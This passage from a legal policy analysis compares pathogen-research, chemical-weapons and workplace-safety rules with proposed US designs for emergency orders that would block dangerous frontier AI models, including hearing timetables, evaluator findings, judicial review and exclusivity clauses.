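The fourth test would require officials to name a workable precaution, such as human approval before a model starts a training run, and they usually could not demand that the business close. The SeaWorld court distinguished its case from one in which the only remedy would have been to shut a chemical plant. If no safeguard worked on a very dangerous model, the clause would fail where it was most needed, because the developer could argue that no precaution was feasible.

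A developer could also argue that it can't control what criminals do with its model. The court mentioned an employer that escaped liability because it could not prevent violence by residents of apartments it managed. But a company that runs a chatbot controls who uses it and what the chatbot refuses to do, much as SeaWorld controlled who went near the whales. The comparison with the apartments becomes much stronger once the company has released the model's weights.

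The SeaWorld case was easier than most AI cases would be, because people had already died. It was also slow, with the court ruling four years after Brancheau's death, and the fine was $7,000.

### Pathogen research: from agents to outcomes

The US government deliberately moved away from lists in 2026. Its 2012 policy gave extra scrutiny to research on 15 named agents and toxins if the work involved any of seven kinds of experiment. A broader 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after that deadline.

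The new policy describes itself as a shift from a "list-based approach to a risk-based approach". It bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research" on any biological agent. Research falls under the ban if it aims at, achieves or carries a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making the agent more harmful or helping it spread or resist treatment, and if it also "could result in significant negative societal consequences".

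This is still partly a list, but of outcomes instead of organisms. The change matters for mirror bacteria, which the policy expressly includes under its first outcome. A chemist who wanted to make them for medical purposes could lose federal funding, even though the FRONTIER Act's weapons pathway might not cover her work.

Some of the outcomes are very broad. One is altering an agent's host range, which researchers do whenever they adapt a human virus to infect mice to test a vaccine. Whether such work is forbidden depends on how the policy defines societal consequences. It defines them as substantial harm to areas such as public health, farming, the economy, national security or the environment. The policy sets no minimum number of deaths or dollars. Experts interviewed in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) worry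 that the restrictions will weaken preparation for future outbreaks.

The policy is more helpful about probability. An experiment "has the potential" for an outcome if relevant experts would expect it with "non-trivial likelihood". Outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely do not count. The policy sets no numerical threshold, but it specifies whose judgment to use and which outcomes to exclude, which is more guidance than the FRONTIER Act gives on "material".

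#### Who applies the general words

Before the government funds a project, the lead researcher assesses the proposal against the definition and signs a statement, the institution checks it, and the funding agency checks it again. If the work might produce one of the seven outcomes, an independent review body assesses it, normally within 90 days. That body may also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers say their work is not covered. A researcher who fails to report dangerous work can lose federal life-sciences funding for up to five years, so researchers in doubt have a good reason to report their work or choose another project.

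By early December 2026 there was little experience to judge. The review body was due by 18 October and guidance for institutions by 17 November, but the new funding terms are not due until 16 January 2027. An earlier suspension of federally funded research of this kind stays in force until agencies have issued their guidance and set up the reviews. On 28 July, NIH told researchers in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that it was still working on implementation.

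The policy mostly controls what the government pays for. According to a footnote, stopping privately funded work would need further legislation. Nobody has a right to a research grant, so officials can attach vaguer conditions to grants than they could to a company's own product. A developer would have a much stronger case for demanding a precise reason if the government blocked its model.

The policy also largely exempts research done only on computers, including the design of new forms of biological agents, unless a foreign entity of concern is involved. It calls for the White House science office to convene a group to monitor AI and biology, but does not ban the use of AI in hazardous projects, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). If a scientist builds a model's design in a laboratory, the policy applies to that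 work.

### Broad bans and narrow inspections

Each of these fields still uses a list alongside general wording, often for routine checks. For example, the US pathogen policy leaves in place the Federal Select Agent Program, which requires laboratories that hold listed agents to register and accept inspections.

| Field | General prohibition or duty | Narrower list | What the list adds |
|---|---|---|---|
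| Chemical weapons | Toxic chemicals held for a forbidden purpose | The three schedules | Declarations and routine inspections |
| US drug law | Analogues meant for human consumption | Scheduled drugs | Registration, records and inspection for lawful handlers |
| US workplace safety | Recognised serious hazards | Specific standards | Violations that an inspector can prove without the four tests |
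| US pathogen research | No federal money for dangerous gain-of-function work | Select agents | Registration, security rules and inspections |

Lists suit inspection because inspection burdens people who have done nothing wrong. A laboratory has to know in advance whether it must register, and a rule covering "anything dangerous" would leave thousands of laboratories unsure. A ban on poisoning people with chemicals doesn't burden an honest factory, however broadly the drafters word it.

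Some AI bills do the opposite. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill provides for broad testing and the FRONTIER Act provides for broad incident reporting, but both set much narrower grounds for stopping a model.

There are good reasons for the difference. Blocking a frontier model hurts an honest developer and millions of users, so a broad prohibition does far more harm in AI than it does with nerve agents. Broad inspection is also easier in AI, because the government would test models from a few large companies, whereas the OPCW has to choose among thousands of chemical plants.

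## Designs between a closed list and open discretion

Under the FRONTIER Act and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, officials would learn of more dangers than they could act on. Each of the five designs below would either let officials act on more of those dangers without an open-ended ground for blocking a model, or keep the ground narrow and make it harder to misuse. Most are easiest to follow as changes to section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, which governs emergency orders.

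### How an emergency order works

In the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, an order goes through these stages:

1. The Secretary of Commerce makes a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but doesn't need that official's agreement.
2. The developer gets notice and a chance to respond or fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing why the risk is too close to wait.
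3. The Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once. It must describe what the developer may not do and what would end the order. Four congressional committees get a copy within three days.
4. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request.
5. The Secretary can then issue a final order, which needs a written finding with facts and reasons and lasts 90 days. If the developer never asks for a hearing, this can happen as soon as the 10 days are over.
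6. The Secretary can renew the final order for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding each time based on the facts at that point.
7. Once there is a final order, the developer can challenge it in the federal district court in Washington.

At the hearing, the Secretary has to hand over the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. Federal contracting rules use the same phrase to mean enough information to support a reasonable belief. If it means the same here, a hearing would stop a baseless order but probably not a weakly supported one. The hearing officer may also be someone the Secretary chose.

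A final finding must include a technical assessment if the Secretary has published relevant test methods. A Secretary who publishes none therefore has less to prove, which gives an agency that is supposed to develop tests a reason not to publish them.

#### The timetable

A provisional order lapses after 45 days, or seven days after the Secretary decides the hearing, or when a final order replaces it, whichever comes first. If the Secretary serves the order on day 0 and uses all the time allowed, the developer's choices look like this:

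| When the developer asks for a hearing | Decision due by | Provisional order lapses by |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Day 31 | Day 38 |
| Day 8 | Day 38 | Day 45 |
| Day 10 | Day 40 | Day 45 |
| Never | No hearing | Day 45, though a final order can replace it from day 11 |

The hearing and the seven days after it take at most 37 days, so each day the request is delayed before day 8 adds a day to the order's maximum length. If the request comes on day 10, the Secretary has only five days to issue a final order after the decision, but a competent department would draft one during the hearing.

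The seven days run even if the Secretary wins the hearing. A Secretary who decides early but hasn't finished the written finding could lose the order, and so has a reason to use the full 30 days. The text sets no penalty for missing the deadline, but the Secretary can't issue a final order without deciding the hearing, and the provisional order still ends on day 45.

Courts cannot review a provisional order until a final order is issued, except in constitutional challenges to the law. A developer who wants quick court review might therefore skip the hearing, hoping for a final order on day 11, but the Secretary could wait until day 45. If the developer instead requests a hearing on day 1, the order should have either lapsed or become open to challenge by day 38.

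The court must set a schedule within 10 days of the lawsuit, but it has no deadline to rule. The order stays in force unless the judge suspends it, and the judge can overturn it only if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. The text doesn't limit the number of renewals. A final order issued on day 45 runs to day 135, and three renewals would extend it to day 405, so an emergency could last more than a year. The developer can apply to have the order lifted at any time, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days.

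The Secretary has to publish final orders but not provisional ones. Users would notice if a chatbot disappeared, but a 45-day limit on a company's internal research could stay secret from everyone except the company, the department and Congress.

### A residual clause tied to the severity floor

Congress could add a catch-all to the FRONTIER Act's list of pathways, such as "any other conduct that causes death, injury or damage on this scale". The government would still have to show a material risk of harm above the severity floor from a single incident, but it would no longer have to show that the danger falls under a named pathway.

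This would cover the drone attack on a stadium and the hospital overdoses from earlier examples, and it would settle most of the doubt about mirror bacteria. It is also easier to apply than SB 1047's residual clause, because a court would count casualties or dollars instead of deciding whether one kind of harm is as severe as another.

But the clause would also cover ordinary accidents. If a railway used a frontier model to help run its signals and testers found a fault that could cause a fatal crash, the Commerce Secretary could suspend the model, even though the rail regulator could fix the problem by making the railway stop using it. The July text would allow an order limited to railway signals, and it requires the Secretary to lift any part of an order that doesn't help to prevent an imminent catastrophic risk. However, the Secretary could begin by suspending the whole model, and a developer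 who applies for a narrower order may wait up to 14 days for an answer.

A court might also read the clause as covering only conduct similar to the listed pathways. Congress could prevent that by adding "whether or not similar to the conduct listed above", but the list would then have almost no legal effect, since any conduct that could do enough harm would count. The severity requirement would still let a company rule out a block over its model's opinions or its effect on jobs, which is much of what supporters of closed lists want.

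The clause does nothing about election manipulation, a bloodless coup or psychological dependence, because the floor would exclude them as before.

### Power to add a category later

The FRONTIER Act gives officials no power to add a danger to its list. The Under Secretary can only raise the thresholds that determine which models and companies the law covers, and a change can't take effect until 180 days after publication. Anthropic's June framework suggests that an agency could keep "implementation guidance" current through rulemaking, with safeguards against too much discretion, but this is a much smaller power than adding a new ground for blocking a model.

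#### By regulation

An agency writing a binding regulation normally has to publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons for its final choice. Khan thinks this open consultation makes it harder for companies to capture the agency and lets them plan for the rules. She also warns that an "adaptive" institution is one with discretion, which leaves it open to influence from whoever has the most technical knowledge, usually the AI companies.

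The process is slow. Suppose the agency allows 60 days for comments and takes another 90 to write the final rule, which then has to wait 180 days before taking effect, as a change to the thresholds does. The new category would take effect 330 days after the proposal. Agencies can skip the comment period for good cause, but courts read that exception narrowly.

An official who can add categories quickly could also use that power to favor a company. When the official adds a category after a worrying test result, they know whose model it will affect, and could word it to cover that model but not a friendly company's. Congress, by contrast, writes its list before it knows which company will have which ability.

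#### By a fast vote of Congress

Congress can't leave the decision to one committee or one chamber. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that a measure with legal effect has to pass both chambers and go to the president. But Congress can set rules that limit debate and guarantee a vote by a fixed date, so a Senate minority can't block it.

The most important choice is then what happens if Congress does nothing. If a new category stands unless Congress rejects it, a president who likes the category can veto the rejection, and Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override the veto. If the category needs approval, its opponents need only one chamber to vote no.

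Federal drug law offers a useful compromise in a temporary power that the Supreme Court upheld in *Touby*. The Attorney General can control a new drug for up to two years after 30 days' notice, while the slower permanent process continues. An AI law could let the Secretary add a danger to the list for 180 days, and the addition would become permanent only if Congress approved it. That period would outlast a recess like the one the House took before the November election.

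Some new categories, such as political persuasion, would also need their own measure of harm to get past the severity floor.

### A broad ground with orders that expire

Congress could allow a provisional order based on any severe danger but require a listed danger for a final order. Officials would have up to 45 days to investigate a danger the drafters hadn't foreseen, and if they couldn't connect it to the list, the developer could carry on.

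Forty-five days is a long time in this industry. If a new model stays competitive for six months, a 45-day block takes away a quarter of that time. The restrictions on Fable 5 in June lasted only 18 days and still did considerable damage. Yet 45 days may be too short to gather the evidence officials need, since the laboratory work in the trial by Hong and colleagues took eight weeks. An expiring order works better for hacking risks, because testers can get results within days.

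The greater problem is that an expiry date restrains officials less when the ground is broad. The July text bars a second provisional order against similar conduct unless the facts are materially different. An official soon runs out of different facts to justify an order under a closed list, but under a broad ground could follow an order about elections with one about fraud and another about jobs. Three such orders would keep a model off the market for 135 days without a final order, and so without ordinary court review.

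Congress could fix this by capping the total number of days each model can be blocked, whatever reasons the Secretary gives. It should also let a court review the first order immediately. The 45 days without court review are easier to defend if the Secretary must cite a listed catastrophe than if any severe danger is enough.

### A narrow ground that needs an outside evaluator's finding

Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed evaluator who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary, but the Secretary can also act without a referral. A stricter law could require such a finding before any order, so that no official could block a model alone.

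Requiring the Secretary and the evaluator to agree before blocking a model would reduce false alarms but let more dangerous models through. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 model in 100 is dangerous, and that the Secretary and the evaluator each catch 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of harmless ones. For every 100 models, the Secretary acting alone would block an average of 0.8 dangerous models and 9.9 harmless ones. If both had to agree and their mistakes were independent, they would block 0.64 dangerous models and about one harmless one. False alarms would fall by 90%, while the share of dangerous models that got through would rise from 20% to 36%. In practice, both would rely on many of the same tests, so their mistakes would overlap and the second opinion would remove fewer false alarms.

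Anthropic's "cabined discretion" option is a version of this design, because the agency could act only on the framework's four listed violations, not on its own view of the risk. The finding of significant catastrophic risk could come from the independent evaluation or the developer's own risk assessment, so a developer who honestly reports a serious danger could give the agency grounds to block the model. That is reasonable, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to soften the report.

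#### Who would make the finding?

Requiring an evaluator's finding before the government can block a model fails when the developer has no evaluator. The July text requires a licensed evaluator only for "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The emergency power covers any company that trains a frontier model. If Congress required a finding without changing those thresholds, the government could not use the power against a smaller developer, however dangerous its model was.

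There would also be a gap at the start. The emergency power has no delayed start date, so it would begin when the bill became law, but developers would have up to a year to hire an evaluator after the first suitable one got a licence.

Anthropic's framework warns that companies may shop for the least demanding evaluator. It suggests that agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones in high-stakes cases, and that pooled industry funding could pay for them. Anthropic's October draft would reportedly let developers pay their own evaluators, who might then go easy on a client to get more work.

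The FRONTIER Act partly counters this. The Under Secretary must revoke an evaluator's licence if models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the evaluator had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. The Act also protects evaluators from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. An evaluator that wants to keep its licence therefore risks more by missing a danger than by raising a false alarm. This works well as long as the Secretary can ignore a weak referral.

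The evaluator's capacity is another limit. Khan says OpenAI's June blueprint proposes a compulsory government evaluation before release, but the evaluator couldn't block a model, and the developer could release it if the evaluator missed the deadline. She concludes that the requirement would only be as strong as the agency's staffing. A law that requires an evaluator's finding before a block has the same weakness, because the government couldn't block the model if the finding were late. Khan suggests that government evaluators could be faster and more independent than a new private evaluation industry, because there are only about five frontier laboratories. They would be independent of the companies, but the second opinion would come from the same government that wants the block.

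### A judge's order instead of the Secretary's

Anthropic's October draft reportedly adds a judge to the process. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, evaluators would come from a Commerce Department registry and would have to tell the department within 72 hours about any imminent threat. The department could then ask the federal district court in Washington for a suspension, which only a judge there could order. It is unclear whether the department could go to court without an evaluator's report.

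For an agency limited to lawsuits, the June framework gave Congress two options. Congress could let the agency impose provisional remedies in imminent cases, which would be reversed after a set period unless a court upheld them, or it could put the lawsuits on a fast track. Press accounts suggest that the draft doesn't let the department issue a provisional order by itself.

The main benefit of the draft is that a judge, who doesn't work for the president, would weigh the evidence before the model goes offline. The government would have to persuade the judge that the danger is real. Under the FRONTIER Act, a court reviews the decision afterward and considers only whether the Secretary acted reasonably. Had the draft been law in June, Commerce Secretary Lutnick would have had to show a court the evidence of a jailbreak, which Anthropic says it received only verbally.

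The public bears the risk of delay. If the evaluator takes three days to report, the department takes a week to prepare its case and the judge takes two weeks to decide, a dangerous model stays available for 24 days. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer bears the risk of delay, because a harmless model could be offline for up to 45 days before the case reaches a court.

In other cases, federal judges can already issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side if the harm is immediate. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period. If the draft allowed such orders, the wait for a judge might be only a few hours. The heavy burden of proof that Nathan Calvin sees in the draft would then be a bigger obstacle than having to go to court.

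A judge with no technical background may rely heavily on the evaluator, which makes the evaluator's independence even more important. Neither the evaluator nor the judge can add to a closed list of grounds in the statute, so both designs protect against misuse of the blocking power but don't allow a model to be blocked over an unlisted danger.

### Can other officials act anyway?

These limits do little if officials can bypass them by using another law. LawAI complained that the government's June response to Anthropic's models relied on ad hoc and potentially questionable powers and gave the company no due process. Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft address this with an exclusivity clause, which makes one procedure the only lawful one.

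The FRONTIER Act's clause would apply only when an official acts because of an imminent catastrophic risk. In those cases, section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a frontier model "in whole or in substantial part". No other statute could authorise such an action unless it expressly referred to section 8, and a developer could sue to stop one. The bill summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) also describes the clause as covering action "on imminent-catastrophic-risk grounds".

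The clause gives officials an incentive to cite grounds other than catastrophic risk. An official who says that a model could kill thousands of people next week has to go through the notices, findings and hearings of section 8, while one who cites foreign military intelligence, as Lutnick did in June, can use export law instead.

The words "in substantial part" make it harder for an official to hide the real reason for a block, because a court can consider more than the stated reason. If the Secretary's letter cited export law but the Secretary had told Congress that the real worry was a catastrophic cyberattack, the developer would have a good case, though a more careful official would leave less evidence.

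The same gap is useful for unlisted dangers because agencies keep their existing powers over matters such as consumer fraud and privacy. This makes the FRONTIER Act's closed list less restrictive in practice than it appears.

As The News International describes it, the bar on other agencies in Anthropic's draft applies whatever the reason. An official therefore couldn't avoid it by citing a danger the list leaves out, even a real one.

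Reports of Anthropic's draft mention only suspending a model, so, as noted earlier, it is unclear whether export controls would still be allowed. The FRONTIER Act's clause is broader on this point, covering "suspending, restricting, conditioning, or otherwise limiting" a model.

The FRONTIER Act also names the president, but reports on the draft don't mention him. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the Supreme Court refused to treat the president as an "agency" under a general statute that didn't mention him. If the draft's full text doesn't mention the president either, a president could argue that the bar doesn't apply to him.

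### The revised FRONTIER Act

Trahan's rewrite could change parts of this. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that she released a section-by-section summary on 19 November, but the full text was still unpublished ten days later. The bill would now set a floor for state law, so more protective state laws would survive. Lau and colleagues add that it would expand incident reporting, along with the new disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement. Neither account mentions a change to the emergency orders or the list of catastrophic risks.

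If the list stays the same, the new audits could produce findings that result in no action. An auditor might discover that a company lets a model design its successor with almost no supervision. Under the July text, auditors refer a case for an emergency order only if they find an imminent catastrophic risk, so this auditor might have no grounds to refer the case.

The floor could matter more for unlisted dangers than the audits do. The July text would override state rules on catastrophic risk that require approval before a model is released. With a floor, a state could probably keep or pass such a rule, on broader grounds than the federal ones. Section 8's exclusivity clause wouldn't prevent this, because it applies only to federal officials. A developer might then avoid a federal order over automated AI research but still need California's permission to release its model.

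### One unlisted danger under each design

Suppose testers tell the Commerce Department that a company is about to let the AI-research model from the opening example build its successor with nobody checking the work. The testers have no evidence about what the successor will do.

| Design | Could the government stop the unsupervised research? | How soon? |
|---|---|---|
| Residual clause with the severity floor | Doubtful, because officials would still have to predict a disaster above the floor | At once, but the final order would probably fail |
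| New category | Yes, if its wording covers research that makes other dangers worse | About 11 months by ordinary regulation; 30 days with a temporary listing |
| Broad ground with expiring orders | Yes, for up to 45 days | At once |
| Outside evaluator's finding | Only if the list includes AI research, as Anthropic's June framework does | When the evaluator reports |
| Judge's order | Not under Anthropic's October draft as reported | Never, unless Congress changes the list |

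The residual clause works less well here than it would for a drone attack or a laboratory accident, because there is no evidence of a particular disaster. Removing the pathways doesn't provide that evidence.

An expiring order and a temporary listing would work better together than either would alone. On day 0 the Secretary could issue a provisional order that stops only the unsupervised research, so customers would keep the model. The Secretary could also give 30 days' notice that day of a new category for AI research. The category would exist by day 30, and the provisional order could last until day 45, or day 38 if the company asked for a hearing on day 1. That would leave the Secretary at least eight days to issue a final order under the new category, unless an early hearing decision caused the provisional order to lapse sooner.

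The company would object that the Secretary had stopped its work and then written a rule to justify it, and in this example that is what happened. Congress could partly answer this objection by requiring the new category to apply to every developer whose models have the same ability, and by letting a judge review the provisional order in its first two weeks. It could also require an evaluator's finding for the new category, which would make it harder to invent a danger to hurt one company. Each safeguard would make the power slower to use, and a company that knew the order was coming could use the delay to finish training the successor.
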